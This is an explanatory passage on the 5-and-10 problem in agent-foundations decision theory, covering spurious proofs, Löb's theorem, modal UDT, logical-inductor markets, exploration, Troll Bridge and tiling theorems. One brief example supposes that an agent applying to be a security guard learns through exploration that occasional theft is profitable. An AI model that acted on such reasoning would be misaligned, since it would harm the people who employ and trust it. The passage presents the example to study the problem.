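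These works also ask a broader question than the note does. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a fixed program returned an output that it does not return. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic such a program would break, and how that would affect other programs. They wonder whether the question makes sense for very simple programs, such as a rock with "Low" written on it. In their view, nobody has a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals, and it isn't clear that one exists. The LessWrong wiki entry, last edited in March 2026, now describes the 5-and-10 problem as the question of how to construct such a theory. Fallenstein's note instead looks for decision rules that don't need one.

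### Modal UDT

Modal UDT restates Slepnev's agents in provability logic, a simple formal language for reasoning about what S can prove. Like Soares and Fallenstein's procedure, it checks the outcomes from best to worst, stops at the first one that S proves some action leads to, and takes that action. If S proves this for none of the outcomes, it takes a default action. In the ordinary choice between $5 and $10, this agent takes the $10.

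Modal UDT does worse in a variant with two actions and three outcomes. Action 2 always leads to the middle outcome. Action 1 leads to the best outcome, unless S proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it leads to the worst. If S is sound, this exception never applies to an agent that takes action 1. A program that returns 1 without reasoning therefore gets the best outcome, but modal UDT takes action 2.

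To see why, let X be the statement that action 1 implies the worst outcome, and suppose that S proves X:

1. S also proves that action 2 leads to the middle outcome, so the agent's search never goes further down the list than that.
2. If the agent takes action 1, it must therefore have found a proof that action 1 leads to the best or the middle outcome.
3. An action can't have two outcomes, so S could combine that proof with the proof of X to prove that the agent does not take action 1.
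4. By the rules of this world, action 1 then leads to the worst outcome, so X is true.

S can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent takes action 2, and X is vacuously true.

The chicken rule doesn't help, because it works only when S also proves the natural theorem about the same action, which in this world would be that action 1 leads to the best outcome. S can't prove that theorem, because the agent would then take action 1, and S would already have proved that the agent doesn't. S proves exactly one outcome for each action, which would normally suggest that the agent understands its options.

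The failure can also be understood through alternative models of arithmetic. These structures obey all the axioms of S but contain extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones, and an extra number can encode a "proof" that isn't a real proof. S can't rule these structures out. The agent takes action 1 in some of them, but only where there is a "proof" that it won't. So when the agent works out what would happen if it took action 1, it is in effect considering only structures in which S "proves" something false.

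In the world with three outcomes, the agent could apparently have done better just by choosing differently. This distinguishes the problem from the more general one that every agent does badly in some world. For any agent, we can design a world that runs a copy of it and punishes whoever acts as the copy does. That world would punish the original agent whatever it did, because its copy would do the same.

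### Bets on an action the agent never takes

The failure doesn't depend on proofs. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including ones it has not had time to prove or refute. It works like a betting market in which programs called traders buy and sell bets on statements. The prices serve as probabilities, and the market sets them so that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

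*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that chooses between $5 and $10 every day. The agent uses the market to estimate its expected utility conditional on taking the $5 and conditional on taking the $10, and it takes the $5 only if the first estimate is higher. We would hope the agent learns to take the $10, but there is a logical inductor with which it ends up taking the $5 every day.

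In this market, one trader starts with most of the money and places conditional bets, which the market cancels if the condition turns out to be false. The trader bets that taking the $5 will yield $5 and that taking the $10 will yield nothing. The agent uses the resulting prices and takes the $5, so the first bet is correct and the market cancels the second. The trader loses nothing and places the same bets the next day, and the other traders don't have enough money to move the price. The bet about the $10 has the same role as the spurious proof, because it keeps the agent from taking the $10 and so is never shown to be wrong.

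The argument shows only that some logical inductor fails. When a commenter under the post asked whether the rich trader was typical of the difficulty, another replied that these markets are hard to analyse, so researchers often have to study the worst case, though they can expect such cases to correspond to real problems. A different fix would be to give probability 1 to everything already proved and make the market respect the basic rules of logic. That works for this example because S can prove both payouts, but the reason to use a logical inductor is to make decisions when the agent can't prove what its actions lead to.

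Garrabrant considers making the agent explore by taking either action whenever the market gives it a probability below some small number ε, much as the chicken rule would. Anyone who bets that the $10 is worth nothing now loses money each time the agent explores. In the long run the agent takes the $10 in all but about a fraction ε of its choices.

Exploration is dangerous, because an agent that makes many decisions will eventually try something disastrous. It can also lead the agent to the worse choice. Suppose the agent gets the money it takes plus a bonus of $100 times the market's probability that it takes the $5. An agent that reliably takes the $5 gets nearly $105, while one that reliably takes the $10 gets little more than $10. The market can't predict when the agent will explore, so exploring doesn't change the bonus. When the agent explores, it therefore always finds that taking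 the $10 earns $5 more than taking the $5, and it settles on the $10.

*Embedded Agency* gives a more familiar example, in which an agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might not predict a rare, random theft, and it might go unpunished, so the agent would learn from exploration that stealing is profitable. But if the agent stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

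### The version in *Embedded Agency*

Demski and Garrabrant contrast an embedded agent with someone playing a video game. The player is outside the game and can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures, so comparing one button with another has a clear meaning. An embedded agent has no such function. Its own choice is a fact about the world, and if it knows itself well enough, it may know what it will choose before it chooses.

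Their example is in effect Fallenstein's meliorizer, with taking the $10 as its default. If the agent searches long enough, it always takes the $5, this time because it finds a spurious proof that taking the $10 yields $0.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", because the agent treats the two actions differently. If it looked for short proofs first and accepted a ranking in either direction, it would take the $10 in this simple world. But they repeat Slepnev's warning that a spurious proof can stay short when the world becomes harder to predict.

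*Embedded Agency* gives two reasons why uncertainty often wouldn't solve the problem, although many people suggest it would, since no real agent can be sure that its hardware will work. First, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can make the usual mistake within that 95%. Second, hardware failures are a bad guide to what an action would normally lead to. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly, because in that case it would be insane. If this is why it goes left, its reasoning is faulty even though its expectation is accurate.

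A commenter on the forum version, Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), proposed a more careful use of chance. The agent would choose a probability p of taking the $10, which could be extremely small but never 0 or 1, and look for a proof of how its expected payout depends on p. Garrabrant replied with a case in which two identical agents face the choice and both get nothing if they choose differently. S can prove that the twins act alike, which makes the expected payout 5 + 5p. But if S also proves that the twin takes the $5, it proves that the expected payout is 5 − 5p. Garrabrant assumed that an agent with two conflicting answers takes the $5 by default. A proof that the twin takes the $5 would then lead both agents to take it, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The commenter answered that each twin would have its own tiny chance of acting differently, so S couldn't prove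 that they act alike.

Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that our idea of choice is incomplete even when an agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum. They don't expect future AI systems to lose money this way. When people write down a decision problem, they describe a world with a place for an agent and then try different agents there. They have already done most of the work by separating the agent from everything else. The agent has to make this separation from inside the world, where it can't observe how the world depends on its choice. Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the possibility that there are no correct logical counterfactuals and agents just invent them, but they think this leaves a mystery, since intelligent agents do somehow manage to make decisions.

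People rarely have this trouble. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5." This prediction is absurd but harmless, because they take the $10. A formal agent can make an equally absurd prediction about taking the $10 while taking the $5, and thinking for longer won't necessarily correct it.

### Is the agent just badly designed?

The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to the step in which the agent proves that, if a certain statement X is provable, it will take the $5. The agent can't prove this if it accepts any proof that ranks the two actions, because it might first find one that favours the $10. If it looks only for a proof of X, the step is valid, but its designer has hard-coded it to look for one arbitrary statement. Such an agent could never take the $10, so we would learn little from its behaviour.

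This is a fair objection to some versions of the argument, but the meliorizer fits neither description. It accepts any proof that the $5 is better, not just a proof of X, and no natural proof can end its search. It also takes the $10 whenever it runs out of time. It treats the actions differently because it has a default, as cautious designs often do.

A commenter under the post replied that the problem isn't specific to any one agent and described it as a test of what an agent's reasoning implies about a world in which it takes the $5. Often we can't run this test without changing the agent, but how the changed agent fails may still be instructive.

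Demski has answered a similar objection, that the agent in *Embedded Agency* hasn't failed because it was never defined to find the best action. Demski replied that the agent still does badly, and that someone who had never heard of spurious proofs might write it by accident. People had once seriously proposed something like it. For agents that rely on proofs, Demski recommended modal UDT's method of looking for the highest utility that S proves some action will bring. This avoids the failure with the $5 and $10 but runs into a problem called Troll Bridge.

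In Troll Bridge, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. If S is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses, and the agent gets −10. S is consistent, so crossing is safe. But suppose S proves that crossing leads to −10. If the agent crossed, it would have found a proof that crossing leads to something better, and the two proofs together would show that it doesn't cross. S could also prove that the agent does cross, by following its steps, so S would be inconsistent and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if S proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, S therefore proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent stays put. As in the world with three outcomes, the agent rejects a safe action because it reasons that it would take that action only if its own logic were inconsistent.

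Demski notes that the 5-and-10 problem disappears if the agent considers only its surroundings and ignores what it knows about its own code. People seem to do something like this when they imagine taking the $5 without asking why they would. Nobody has worked out in general what an agent should ignore.

### Tiling without proofs

MIRI continued to study tiling in proof-based agents. In December 2014 it released Nate Soares's *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, which builds on Fallenstein and Soares's earlier demonstration that certain proof-based agents can approve successors. Logical inductors later gave researchers a way to study tiling in agents that rely on probabilities.

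A tiling theorem for logical inductors followed in 2018. It concerns an agent that chooses 0 or 1 every day and knows a formula for its utility given any infinite sequence of choices. Under certain assumptions, the agent eventually expects no gain from handing over its next few choices to another algorithm. The theorem covers only algorithms whose choices the agent could efficiently work out in advance, which excludes the cleverer successors that make tiling interesting.

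The formula itself solves the 5-and-10 problem, without the theorem. For any past day, the agent can put the other choice into the formula and calculate what it would have got, so it learns to take the $10 and to cross Troll Bridge. But in a world that depends only on what the agent does, nothing can respond to a prediction of what it will do. The agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as it would if it used the comparison in Schmidhuber's theorem.

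Without such a formula, the agent would have to estimate its utility conditional on a series of choices it almost never makes, and these estimates are very unstable. Rewriting its own code is one such choice. If the agent underestimates the value of a good rewrite, it never makes the rewrite and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate, as with the $10 in Garrabrant's market.

The theorem also assumes that the agent expects its own choice, whatever it turns out to be, to do as well as the best particular choice, even if it has recently been acting out of character. This self-trust is hard to extend over long periods. A swimmer may be sure that steady swimming would get them to a distant island and still stay on shore, because small doubts about whether they would keep going add up over many strokes.

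An agent can also have a good reason to rewrite itself, as another of Garrabrant's examples shows. Suppose the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss before choosing between $5 and $10. After heads, it also gets $100 if an accurate predictor, which has not seen the coin, predicts that it would have taken the $5 after tails. An agent that takes the $5 after tails and the $10 after heads averages $57.50. But once the agent has seen tails, it can no longer get the bonus and prefers the $10, so it takes the $10 either way and averages $10. Before the toss, it would want to rewrite itself to take the $5 after tails. UDT is meant to remove this motive by choosing the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance.

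In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues set out to prove that UDT agents tile. These agents maximize expected utility, calculated from the beliefs they had before they observed anything, and don't need proofs about their actions. The paper gives mathematical sketches for two versions of UDT.

UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, meaning an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that a policy's utility depends only on the behaviour it produces, whether or not the agent rewrites itself. Any policy that includes a rewrite then has the same expected utility as some policy that produces the same behaviour without one, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that chooses all its actions in one calculation never has to trust its later self.

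UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, so it has to reason about choices it has not yet made, which can go wrong even without a spurious proof. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If on each occasion it expects to press red on the other, it presses red both times and gets $5. To prove that UDT 1.0 tiles, Demski and colleagues have to assume that such coordination failures don't occur. They also assume that the agent can tell how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, which they compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it.

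The paper handles actions the agent doesn't take by conditioning on "I do a". This makes sense if the agent doesn't yet know its own policy, because it can then treat each action as possible. So Demski and colleagues start from an agent without the self-knowledge that causes the trouble in *Embedded Agency*, but they don't assume that its beliefs about the other actions are correct. An agent that wrongly expects nothing for taking the $10 can satisfy the assumption behind the theorem for UDT 1.1. It takes the $5 and sees no reason to rewrite itself, so the mistake persists.

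A realistic agent might know its own code but not have had time to work out what it will do. Demski and colleagues want to model such an agent with a form of logical induction, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so they are a poor basis for advance commitments. The agent would also need sensible expectations about statements of the form "in this state of belief, I do a", most of which are too long for the inductor's market to have priced. Demski and colleagues suggest some extra conditions on the agent's beliefs, such as that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would allow a more realistic tiling theorem for UDT 1.0.
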